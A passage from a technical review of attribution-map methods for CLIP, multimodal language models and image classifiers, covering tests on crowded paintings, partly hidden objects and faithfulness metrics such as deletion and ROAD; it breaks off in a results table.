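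CLIP splits each attention layer into several heads, which can attend to different things, but Grad-ECLIP merges them into one head to make its maps. With the original heads, the maps for "dog" and "car" included some of the surroundings, and the researchers infer that the separate heads help the model encode context. Merging them gives a cleaner map of the named object, but it may hide context that the original model used.

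Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoid gradients. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), removes groups of patches and measures how the score changes:

1. Sort the patch vectors into groups with K-means clustering, which puts similar vectors together. The published examples use seven groups.
2. For one group at a time, block all attention to its patches in every layer, so that the classification token can't collect information from them.
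3. Recompute the similarity with the text. If it was $s$ and falls to $s_k$ without group $k$, the group's importance is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

4. Give every patch in the group the value $w_k$.

Blocking attention avoids the grey or blurred patch that ordinary masking leaves in the image. Step 4, however, favours large regions. Suppose the 196 patches of the room photograph fall into four groups, and the original similarity to "clock" is 0.30:

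| Group | Patches | Fall in similarity | Value per patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Hat | 16 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Furniture | 80 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Wall | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clock caused 60 percent of the total fall and has the highest value, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. But only 12 percent of the map's total score lies on the clock, because the furniture covers many more patches. The grouping also limits which objects the map can separate. Two similar hats would probably end up in one group and get the same value, and a small clock grouped with the wall would get the wall's value.

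Agarwal and colleagues show a digital clock on which CCI marks the digits, while other methods miss them or mark other things. They measured how much the marked pixels affect the model, not where those pixels are. As they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet averaged 0.181 with CCI's ranking and 0.246 with Grad-ECLIP's. Lower accuracy means the ranking found more influential pixels. This test somewhat favors CCI, because CCI chooses regions by a similar kind of removal.

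They also used CCI to sort CLIP's errors by whether the map overlapped the object or the background. When they shrank the object within a larger scene, the share of errors they classed as background-driven rose from 15.6 to 33.9 percent for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant beside a railway track but labelled a smaller version of it "freight car". If CLIP relies more on context when an object is small, a correct map should show more of the surroundings. But part of the increase in background-driven errors could come from the measurement, since a smaller object leaves more background for the map to overlap.

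### Seven methods on crowded paintings

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods on CLIP without further training. The test used two collections of artworks, IconArt and ArtDL, with boxes around figures and objects such as angels, beards and ointment jars. CLIP was trained mostly on photographs, so the methods may score lower on these paintings than on photographs. But the scenes are crowded, with nearly five boxes per annotated image in both collections, and Schneider reports results by object size.

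As in the gScoreCAM tests, each map produced one box around its largest marked region. The table gives the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, with each method at its best threshold. Small objects are those that cover less than 1 percent of the image.

| Method | IconArt, small | IconArt, large | ArtDL, small | ArtDL, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 2.2 | 40.7 | 7.2 | 53.0 |
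| LeGrad | 2.3 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 46.8 |
| gScoreCAM | 1.7 | 32.1 | 2.1 | 35.0 |
| Score-CAM | 1.1 | 29.5 | 1.3 | 34.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.7 | 17.8 | 0.7 | 24.8 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.9 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 15.9 |

No method located small objects reliably. Even at the looser threshold of 0.3 IoU, CLIP Surgery found only 8.6 percent of them in IconArt and 20.7 percent in ArtDL. The clock covers 1.6 percent of the photograph, which would put it just above the limit for small objects. For medium-sized objects, the best results at 0.5 IoU were 9.8 percent in IconArt and 22.1 percent in ArtDL.

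CLIP Surgery and LeGrad clearly lead on large objects, but it is less certain which of the two is better. LeGrad ran on a vision transformer and the other six methods on a convolutional version of CLIP, so a difference in scores could come from the model rather than the method. Using a single box per map also works poorly for paintings with several angels, because one box can't fit each angel even if the map marks them all.

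Three attribution methods failed to clearly isolate the thieves on either side of Christ in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*. For the word "thief", Score-CAM and gScoreCAM weakly marked both men, while LeGrad marked only the feet of the one on the right. Schneider suggests that CLIP has no stable visual concept of "thief", in which case no attribution method could recover it. LeGrad's map isn't evidence that the method can single out one figure, because the word "thief" describes both men.

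### Maps for words in generated text

Multimodal language models take an image and write text about it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A map can explain any word they produce. The simplest version multiplies the visual vector for each image region by the weights the model uses to score the chosen word. If $F$ contains the visual vectors and $w_t$ the weights for word $t$, the map is $A_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(F w_t)$.

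Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show a caption in which the model writes "plate" before "fork". The map for "fork" also marks the plate. More generally, they found that the more closely two words were related in the model, the more similar their maps were. They attribute this to interference from words earlier in the text.

The formula suggests a slightly different cause for the overlap. It contains the visual vectors and the weights for "fork", but nothing from the caption. If the image comes first and each token draws only on the tokens before it, the visual vectors can't change when the model later writes "plate", so the overlap comes from visual vectors that fit both words. The formula also gives two occurrences of "hat" the same raw map, even if one refers to the hat on the shelf and the other to the hat on the person.

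Token Activation Map (TAM), the method that Li and colleagues propose, estimates the shared part and subtracts it:

1. Make a raw map $A_k$ for every earlier word $k$ in the prompt and the answer.
2. Measure how relevant each earlier word is to the current one, using the model's text vectors. Set this relevance $r_k$ to zero if the two words are the same, so that the method doesn't erase the object itself.
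3. Average the earlier maps, weighted by relevance, to get an interference map $E = \sum_k r_k A_k / \sum_k r_k$.
4. Choose the scale $s$ that makes $sE$ as close as possible to the current map $A$, in the sense of least squares, and compute $A - sE$.

For example, suppose the map for "fork" is 6 on the fork, 5 on the plate and 1 on the table. If the interference map is 1, 6 and 1 in the same places, $s$ is about 0.97. The subtraction leaves 5.0 on the fork and almost nothing on the table. The plate's value becomes negative, so the plate is removed from the map.

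The method works less well when the objects overlap. If the fork lies on the plate, the interference map may have a value of 5 on the fork instead of 1, and the subtraction then leaves only 1.1 of the fork's original 6. The subtraction would remove the plate from the map even if the model had used it to recognise the fork, so a cleaner map may omit context that the model relied on.

TAM then applies a rank Gaussian filter to remove isolated bright spots. The filter sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, giving the median the most weight. When the values vary more, the weights spread over more of them. A single extreme value has little influence, so a stray spot mostly disappears. A small object that covers only one cell could disappear in the same way.

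*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with a method called ERCR, which begins with three versions of the image, at 50, 75 and 100 percent of its original size. Resizing the image changes where the borders between visual tokens fall on the objects. ERCR makes a map for the same word from each version, aligns the maps with the original image, rescales them and averages them, which weakens any mark that appears in only one version.

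Averaging reduces the dependence on a single grid, but the smaller versions contain less detail. If the model doesn't enlarge them again, each visual token in the half-size version covers twice as much of the original photograph's width. CAMERAS enlarges the image for small objects, whereas ERCR shrinks it.

ERCR also subtracts a context map, but it weights the earlier words differently. For each position in the text, it takes the model's 50 most likely tokens and compares their ranking with the ranking at the current word. Words with less similar rankings get more weight, because their maps are less likely to contain evidence for the current object. TAM instead gives more weight to related words.

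Both papers test Qwen2-VL-2B on captions for 5,000 COCO images. Object overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) between the map for an object word and the object's outline. Blank area is the percentage of the image where the map for a function word such as "the", which should highlight nothing, falls below a threshold. The combined score is the harmonic mean of object overlap and blank area.

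| Version | Object overlap | Blank area | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| TAM's subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Plain average of earlier maps subtracted, with filter | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR's subtraction and filter, one image size | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
| Full ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

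Most of the improvement in the combined score comes from function words. Full ERCR beats TAM by 5.4 points overall but by only 2 points on objects. With a single image size, subtracting a plain average of the earlier maps gives slightly better object overlap than either weighting scheme. Removing a pattern common to many words therefore seems to help locate objects more than identifying one interfering word such as "plate" does.

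Liang and colleagues also measured how much of the score the context subtraction removes. For object words, it removed 83 percent of the score outside the object's outline and 58 percent of the score inside it. If 30 percent of a map's score had been on the object before the subtraction, about 52 percent would be there afterwards. The measurement doesn't separate the score on neighbouring objects from the score on empty background.

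In another test, Liang and colleagues covered the image regions in the top 10 percent of each map and recalculated the probability of the same word, keeping the earlier text fixed. The log probability fell by 1.21 with ERCR and 0.94 with TAM, so ERCR's highest-scoring regions influenced the word more. This is good evidence that the regions ERCR keeps matter to the prediction, but it doesn't rule out that the model also used the context ERCR removed.

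### Object detectors

An object detector gives each object it finds its own class score and box coordinates, so the shelf hat and the worn hat have different outputs. ODAM uses these separate outputs to make a map for each object. It takes the gradient of one detection's output with respect to every location in each feature map, smooths the gradients slightly, and multiplies them by the feature values at the same locations. It then sums the results over all feature maps and keeps only the positive values.

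As in Layer-CAM, each location keeps its own gradient. Suppose one feature map responds equally to the worn hat and the shelf hat. The worn hat still gets a low value in the shelf hat's attribution map if it barely affects that detection. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across locations, so it would mark both hats equally. A weak mark on the worn hat isn't necessarily an error, because a detector can use one hat as context for another.

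ODAM also has an optional training scheme that makes a map for each detection and compares the maps in pairs. It adds a penalty when detections of the same object have different maps, and another when detections of different objects have similar maps. This encourages the detector to base its detections of neighbouring objects on different regions. The training changes the detector's weights, so a clear separation in the maps afterwards doesn't show that the original detector kept the two hats apart.

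## Partly hidden objects

When a person partly hides a clock, the attribution map for the clock may miss the visible part of the dial or mark the person, even if the model has a separate output for the clock. Marking the person may be an error by the attribution method, or the model may have relied on the clock's surroundings because the clock was hard to see. A map can do well on one of these points and badly on another, so each needs its own measurement.

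### Scoring the visible part

Suppose the person's raised arm crosses the middle of the clock. It hides a vertical band 14 pixels wide and leaves a strip of clock 7 pixels wide on each side. The clock's box still measures 28 by 28 pixels, but half of it now contains sleeve. Here are the scores of four maps, each with its positive score spread evenly over one region:

| Region the map marks | Energy score with the box | Share on visible clock | Share on the arm |
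|---|---|---|---|
| The whole box | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The two visible strips | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The arm inside the box | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The two strips and an equal area of wall | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Three of the maps get a perfect energy score, including one that marks no part of the clock. A map can also pass the pointing game without marking the clock, because a peak on the sleeve counts as a hit. Scoring the maps against an outline of the clock's visible pixels avoids both problems. But the first and last maps both have 50 percent of their attribution on the visible clock, although only the first marks the arm. To tell such maps apart, a researcher also needs an outline of the object in front.

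Hiding part of a small object also makes a coarse map worse. With 16-pixel patches, every patch that overlaps the clock still contains some visible part of it. A map that marks all of these patches evenly puts 17 to 38 percent of its score on the visible strips, depending on the clock's position, and at least as much on the arm. Without the arm, the clock's share was 34 to 77 percent.

### Photo Bombing

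Tang and colleagues showed pictures of partly hidden hats but did not report how often the boxes were right. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, made a test that could provide such a count. They built a dataset called Photo Bombing by covering part of the object in ImageNet photographs with a patch and recording which pixels it covered. They then scored each method by how much its result overlapped the patch.

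That result is a set of pixels, not a full map. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels from which the classifier still gives its original answer when a plain masking colour replaces the rest. To get one from any attribution map, they add pixels in order of score until the original class returns. Every pixel in the set counts equally, whatever its score, so the set's overlap with the patch isn't the same as leakage.

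Their own method ranks pixels by responsibility, a quantity from the theory of causation. A region is a cause of the classification if there is some other set of regions that the classifier can do without, but not once this region is missing too. If the smallest such set contains $k$ regions, the responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a region that is not a cause gets 0.

Suppose an image consists of four regions: the left strip of the clock, the right strip, the arm and the wall. Either strip is enough for the classifier to answer "clock". Masking one strip changes the answer only if the other is already masked, so $k=1$ and each strip has a responsibility of 1/2. Masking the arm or the wall never changes the answer, so both have a responsibility of 0.

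A sliding square that covers one strip at a time would give both strips a score of 0, because the model's answer stays the same as long as the other strip is visible. RISE would give each strip 1, but it would also give the arm and the wall 0.75, because three quarters of the random masks leave at least one strip visible. This example favours the causal method but is realistic, because an object in front often splits the one behind into separate pieces.

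Checking every set of pixels would take far too long, so the method approximates:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask them in all 15 possible combinations, and calculate each rectangle's responsibility from the classifier's answers.
3. Divide the rectangles with non-zero responsibility into four again, and repeat. Stop when a rectangle is narrower or shorter than a tenth of the image, or when all four have the same responsibility.
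4. Share each rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels.
5. Repeat the process from 50 random starting divisions, add up the results and rank the pixels.

A tenth of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels, three times the width of a visible strip. Combining 50 different divisions can produce finer detail, but no single division is likely to separate a strip from the arm.

Chockler and colleagues compared the method with seven others, including RISE, extremal perturbations, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. More than 60 percent of the method's explanations didn't touch the patch, which they describe as 20 percent better than RISE, the runner-up. The method's explanations were also consistently smaller, which probably accounts for some of its lead, because a smaller explanation is less likely to touch the patch.

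The study also used COCO photographs in which real objects hide one another, with a classifier designed for partial occlusion. The causal method's explanations covered less than 13 percent of the image on average, compared with 37.8 percent for an older ranking from the same tool, DeepCover. These photographs had no record of where the object in front was, so the comparison shows only that the explanations were smaller.

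The older DeepCover ranking is evidence that results on uncovered objects don't carry over to partly hidden ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), includes a test on photographs with a fully visible red panda pasted in. The older ranking located the panda in 76.7 percent of them, the causal method in 72.3 percent and RISE in 55.8 percent. But on the Photo Bombing images, the older ranking overlapped the patch much more than RISE did. The final paper attributes this larger overlap to the causal method, which contradicts its main result and is probably a slip.

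### The 2026 retest

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, repeated the test with a later form of the method, called ReX, which can divide regions down to an area of 10 pixels. They reported the fraction of each explanation that lay off the patch, which is fairer to large explanations than asking whether they touch it at all. The table shows this fraction for two of the three classifiers, with the explanation's average size as a share of the image:

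| Method | ResNet50, size | ResNet50, off the patch | ViT-B/32, size | ViT-B/32, off the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3% | 97% | 14% | 96% |
| LIME | 5% | 89% | 17% | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 85% | 60% | 92% |
| RISE | 8% | 88% | 28% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 42% | 88% | 46% | 89% |
| KernelSHAP | 66% | 92% | 52% | 92% |

These percentages look high because the patches are small. KernelSHAP needed two thirds of the image to restore ResNet50's answer, which suggests that its ranking was close to arbitrary, yet 92 percent of its explanation was off the patch. It scored 92 percent on all three classifiers, even though its explanations covered between 38 and 66 percent of the image. This is probably because the patches cover about 8 percent of the image, so pixels chosen at random would score about 92 percent.

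By that standard, ReX is the only method in the table that clearly avoids the patch. It put about 3 percent of its ResNet50 explanation there, roughly a third of the chance level. Grad-CAM put 15 percent there, almost twice the chance level. Because the patches lie on the object, a method that concentrates on the object is more likely to hit them than one that selects pixels from all over the image, so this result doesn't mean Grad-CAM favors patches. Grad-CAM's higher score on the vision transformer isn't an improvement, because its explanation for that model covered 60 percent of the image.

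An explanation can also avoid the patch without marking the visible object, so one made entirely of sky would score 100 percent. On separate PASCAL VOC photographs with outlined objects, 64 percent of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 32 percent for Grad-CAM. If the proportions are similar on the Photo Bombing images, about a third of what ReX marks there is neither patch nor object.

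The patches may make the test easier for some methods. Chockler and colleagues describe them as randomly coloured in one passage and black in another. If a method masks with black, masking a black patch changes nothing, so regions entirely inside the patch get no responsibility, even if the classifier relies on them. The 2021 study found that changing the masking colour, from black through to white, altered the average overlap by less than 4 percent, so this effect is unlikely to explain the causal method's lead in that study.

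A more serious limitation is that a plain patch, unlike an arm or a hat, has no class of its own, and the classifier has had no chance to learn that such patches appear near clocks. The researchers also placed the patches so that the classifier's answer stayed the same, which excludes cases where hiding part of the object causes a mistake. Photo Bombing therefore measures whether a method avoids highlighting an uninformative obstacle on an object the model still recognises.

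### The edge between two objects

Attribution maps often have high scores along edges. A clock partly hidden behind an arm has its own outer edge and a second edge where the arm covers it, which follows the shape of the arm. *Seeing Objects in a Cluttered World* (Poland and Saini, 2024) describes how motion in video shows which object an edge belongs to, because the object in front stays whole while the visible part of the one behind grows or shrinks. A single photograph lacks this cue, and a classifier could mistake the arm's edge for part of the clock's shape.

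The shared edge can still be real evidence. A filter that detects edges compares the pixels on its two sides, so its output depends on the arm as well as the clock. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness of an arm pixel, 0.2, from that of a clock pixel, 0.9, and the result of 0.7 adds to the clock score. Integrated gradients would divide this contribution as follows:

| Baseline | Clock pixel | Arm pixel | Total |
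|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With the grey baseline, 43 percent of the positive attribution falls on the arm, and with the black baseline none does. Both maps are correct for the same filter, each relative to its own baseline. A thin line of attribution just inside the arm is therefore weak evidence of an error, and its absence is weak evidence that the model ignored the arm.

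A researcher could test whether the edge between the arm and the clock matters by changing the arm. If a sleeve with the same outline but a different colour leaves the clock score unchanged, its colour didn't matter. If moving the arm slightly, while hiding the same amount of clock, changes the score, the position of the edge probably mattered. Attribution in the middle of the sleeve, far from the clock, is harder to justify, so it makes sense to score it separately from attribution along the edge.

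Leaving out the pixels next to the edge is simpler, but it can remove much of a small object. Trimming one pixel from every side of the two visible strips reduces the visible part of the clock from 392 to 260 pixels, a loss of about a third.

### Measuring the context a model needs

If the arm hides most of the clock, a model may rely more on the rest of the room. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a way to find the surroundings that a prediction needs. They worked with segmentation networks, which give every pixel a class label. Their method keeps the object, replaces everything else with a constant colour, and then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that brings back the network's original confidence on the object:

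$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \circ \max(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0) \rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

Here $R$ marks the object's pixels, $M$ marks the surroundings to restore, $x_M$ is the image with only the object and those surroundings, and $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ at each pixel. The first term penalises large areas of context, and the second penalises any shortfall in the network's confidence on the object. The map is empty if the two strips of clock are enough by themselves, and otherwise it marks the context the network needs, such as the arm or a nearby hat.

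To test grid saliency, Hoyer and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of digits in which one digit always appeared with a particular background texture. The texture filled either the upper or the lower half of the background. Grid saliency placed over 90 percent of its context score in the correct half, while versions based on gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad placed about 50 percent there, no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map because the researchers had created the dependence on texture themselves and had confirmed it by showing that the networks segmented the digit less well when it appeared without the texture.

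In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, most of the attribution to context for correctly labelled riders fell on objects usually found near riders, with bicycles receiving 22 percent. When the network misclassified a rider as an ordinary person, the bicycles' share fell to 10 percent and buildings had the largest share, at 24 percent. A map confined to the rider would not show this difference.

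The Cityscapes results are grouped by class, not by how much of each object is hidden, so they don't show whether hiding part of an object increases the need for context. The maps are also coarse, with 16 by 32 cells for the whole image. Hoyer and colleagues left objects smaller than 10,000 pixels out of the main analysis because a single cell would cover too much of their surroundings.

### Noise on the object or on its surroundings

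In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models rely on context when an object is hard to see. They used an image generator to replace one object in COCO photographs with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one example, a large piece of ham replaces a laptop in an office. The dataset has 18,395 images, including the originals and versions where the new object is the same kind as the original.

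Merlo and colleagues asked six vision-language models to name the object inside a given box. They added random noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole picture, at strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. They counted an answer as correct if its meaning was close enough to the right name, as measured by CLIP's text encoder.

Without noise, the models correctly named about 80 percent of the original objects, but only about 40 percent of the replacements that fitted the scene moderately or badly. With noise of 0.5 on the object, accuracy fell to about 50 percent for the originals and nearly zero for all replacements of a different kind, even those that suited the scene. This is what one would expect if the models were guessing the most common object for that location. For example, guessing "laptop" for a noisy shape on an office desk would probably be right for the original object, but wrong for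 any replacement of a different kind.

Accuracy on the originals was also about 50 percent when the same noise covered the whole picture, so a clear background gave no obvious advantage at this strength. At full strength, the models described original objects better when the surroundings were clear than when they were noisy too. But when an object fitted badly, the models named it better as the noise on its surroundings increased. These results are good evidence that the models use context and that it can mislead them.

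Merlo and colleagues then examined one model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, in more detail. When noise covered the object, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the name of the scene than its correct answers on clear images were. Merlo and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards context. Some of the difference could be a selection effect, since objects typical of the scene are the easiest to guess and so make up more of the correct answers under noise.

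The ratio of total attention weight on the object to total weight on everything else averaged about 0.19 without noise. It was higher when the model answered correctly, mainly in layers 7 to 15. Moderate noise on the object tended to raise it further in correct answers, while severe noise lowered it. The main attention patterns also appeared on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 indoor photographs with no generated objects.

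Under moderate noise, the model attended more to the object, but its correct answers became more closely related to the scene. The answers suggest that the model relied more on the object's surroundings, although an attention map alone might give the opposite impression. Attention weights show where the model gathers information, but not how much that information affects the word it produces.

Noise also differs from a real object in front of the target because it damages the whole target evenly and may leave its rough outline recognisable. An arm in front of a clock completely hides part of it and leaves the rest sharp. Unlike noise, the arm also adds a second object with its own class and a new edge that could pass for part of the clock. The models in COOCo also received the target's box, so they didn't have to locate the target. The results make it plausible that a model would rely on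 the room when an arm hides most of the clock, but they don't show how much must be hidden before this happens.

### Hiding an object in steps

Photo Bombing and COOCo each supply part of a graded test. Photo Bombing averages its results over all the images and doesn't relate the overlap to how much of the object the patch covers. COOCo increases the difficulty in steps, but it measures names and attention instead of scoring attribution maps.

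A test that scored maps while an arm gradually covered the clock would need baselines at every step, because the target shrinks. The visible clock fills 1.6 percent of the picture at the start, 0.8 percent when half is hidden and 0.4 percent when three quarters are hidden, and a uniform map's share on it falls in proportion. The share for a map that always fills the original box evenly would drop from 100 to 50 to 25 percent, so a falling curve could come from the shrinking target alone.

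The researcher would also have to record the model's clock score at each step. If the score stays high while the map moves onto the arm, either the attribution method has failed or the model is using evidence elsewhere in the image. Hoyer and colleagues' way of restoring the surroundings could help show which. If the score drops sharply, the model no longer recognises the clock, and a map with little attribution on the remaining strips may be correct.

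## Whether a tighter map is a more faithful explanation

People who prefer the map that fits the clock most closely are relying on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model recognised the clock.
2. It did so from the clock's pixels.
3. A good map therefore covers the clock and nothing else.

The first premise is easy to check, because the model's score for "clock" is available. The second assumes what an attribution map is supposed to show. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped produce the label "car", a correct map marks the road, but a score based on the car's box penalises the map for doing so. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a tumour classifier trained on X-rays where every tumour image also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier would learn to look for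 the cross, and a doctor would probably reject a map that correctly marked it. The COOCo experiments with noisy objects found that real models also use context.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Even if a model used nothing but the clock, it may have used only the hands, and a map of the whole dial would then include pixels that had no effect on its output.

Researchers can make the second premise true by design, as DiFull does by disconnecting the tiles. Domeniconi and colleagues did it with artificial pictures of circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same mix of backgrounds, so networks can't use the background to identify the class, and they still reached about 99 percent accuracy. A map that marks the background far from the shape is therefore wrong. But the reference map covers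 the whole shape, and a network could tell a square from a triangle by its corners, so even here the map that fits the outline best may not be the most faithful.

### Deletion and insertion

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels the model used, so researchers change the image and measure how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests. In deletion, they remove pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plot the target's probability against the fraction removed. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the probability fell early. In insertion, they start from a blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Neither test uses the object's box, so a map can score better by marking the road if the model relies on it.

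The room photograph shows what deletion rewards. Take the dial-only classifier described earlier and the hallway classifier, which gets 3 of its 10 points from the dial and 7 from the hat. Suppose each gives "clock" a probability of 0.9, which falls in proportion to the evidence removed. The deletion scores for three maps would be:

| Order of removal | Dial-only classifier | Hallway classifier |
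|---|---|---|
| Clock, then the rest at random | 0.007 | 0.322 |
| Clock, then hat | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Hat, then clock | 0.063 | 0.039 |

A map of the clock alone would score best on the pointing game, the energy score and the IoU, but for the hallway classifier it has by far the worst deletion score. For the dial-only classifier, adding the hat to the map doesn't worsen the deletion score, because the probability reaches zero before the hat disappears. Even ranking the hat above the clock worsens the score by only 0.056, because the two objects together fill less than 8 percent of the picture. Deletion therefore detects missing context better than it detects leakage.

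*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore useful secondary evidence early. It uses this to explain why RISE, whose maps are broad, does so well on insertion.

### How removal distorts the output

A photograph with pixels missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may change because the evidence is gone or because the picture looks strange. *What You See is What You Classify* reports that a classifier gives relatively high scores to every class when the picture is completely black.

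The choice of filling matters too. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. They used blur for insertion, which makes mistakes like the "balloon" less likely. The two tests therefore measure the effects of different replacements.

An older test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) trains a new classifier on the altered images so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the new classifier can use the gaps as clues. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing those pixels leaves a gap on the same side. The new classifier can infer the answer from the gap's position, so its accuracy stays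 high and the good map scores poorly.

Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the filled-in image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the gaps. The third is the information that shape would add beyond what the filled-in image already provides. If the gaps are plainly visible, the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information in their shape. If the filling hides them, the second and third terms nearly cancel.

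Their own test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), therefore replaces each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this filling depends on the properties of images, so ROAD works only for vision. ROAD also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99 percent of the computation. Domeniconi and colleagues turn it into a single score:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f(x^{\text{low}}_k) - f(x^{\text{high}}_k)\Big)$$

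Here $f$ is the target's probability, $x^{\text{low}}_k$ is the image after replacing the lowest-ranked fraction $k$ of the pixels, and $x^{\text{high}}_k$ is the image after replacing the highest-ranked fraction $k$. The values of $k$ are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.

These steps are too coarse for the clock. The first replaces about 10,000 pixels of the room photograph, while the clock and hat together cover 3,920. Whether a map ranks the clock above the hat or the hat above the clock, the first step would remove both objects, so the score would be the same.

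ROAD also depends only on the order of the map's values, not their size. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which makes weak areas much brighter, and the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Most of a map's attribution could therefore shift from the clock to the larger hat without changing the ROAD score, as long as each clock pixel still ranked above the hat's pixels.

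The filling doesn't fully remove the influence of a map's shape either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes an experiment that smoothed finished maps without using the model, so the smoothing could not add information about it. The smoothed maps still scored better on ROAD in most comparisons.

Domeniconi and colleagues combine ROAD with two other measures, one of which gives higher scores to maps with less total attribution. On their artificial pictures, the combined score agreed best with the known shapes. But the right answer in those pictures is always a single shape, so rewarding small maps probably helps. On a photograph where the model used context, the same reward would penalise a map that correctly included that context.

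### SEAMS and the search for enough pixels

A map can also be built to pass a test of sufficiency. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduce SEAMS, which looks for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output. (Trędowicz was also the lead author of READ, the method for video.) The model stays frozen while SEAMS optimises a mask for one image:

1. Give every pixel a positive number $u$, set a budget $\alpha$ that starts at 0.25, and compute the mask $M = \mathrm{clip}(\alpha u / \mathrm{mean}(u),\, 0,\, 1)$. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it.
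2. Build a composite from the photograph $x$, a heavily distorted copy and a heavily blurred copy:
$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + M'' \odot x_{\text{distorted}} + N \odot x_{\text{blurred}}$$
with $M'' = \min(1-M, \alpha)$ and $N = 1 - M - M''$.
3. Crop, rotate or recolour the composite at random, pass it through the model, and measure the squared difference from the original output.
4. Adjust $u$ and $\alpha$ to reduce that difference plus a penalty of $2\alpha$, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.

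Dividing by the mean lowers the other pixels' mask values when one pixel's $u$ value rises. If four regions have $u$ values of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.25, their mask values are 0.75, 0.125, 0.06 and 0.06. Raising the first $u$ value to 14 raises its mask value to 0.875 and halves the others. Most pixels therefore end up close to 0 or 1.

For class probabilities on ViT-B/16, the resulting masks had an average budget of 1.5 percent of the image over ten pictures. That is about the area of the clock, but ImageNet objects usually fill much more of the picture. The masks cover only a fragment of the object and do not follow its outline.

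The composite keeps a blurred version of everything outside the fragment, and the fragment isn't always enough without it. In ten images tested on the smaller ViT-S/16, the target's probability averaged 0.93 when the rest of the image was blurred and 0.68 when it was grey. For a coucal, a kind of bird, it fell from 1.00 to 0.26. Trędowicz and colleagues take this gap as a measure of how much the mask relies on the blurred context. A mask confined to the clock could likewise leave out a room whose blurred shapes still supported the answer.

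They compared ten methods on ViT-B/16, filling in removed pixels as ROAD does. The second column below gives the target's probability when only the top 10 percent of pixels are kept. The other two columns summarise the probability as the test removes 10 to 90 percent of the pixels, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. iGOS++ is another method that optimises a mask.

| Method | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top pixels removed first (lower is better) | Bottom pixels removed first (higher is better) |
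|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 39.7 | 80.2 |
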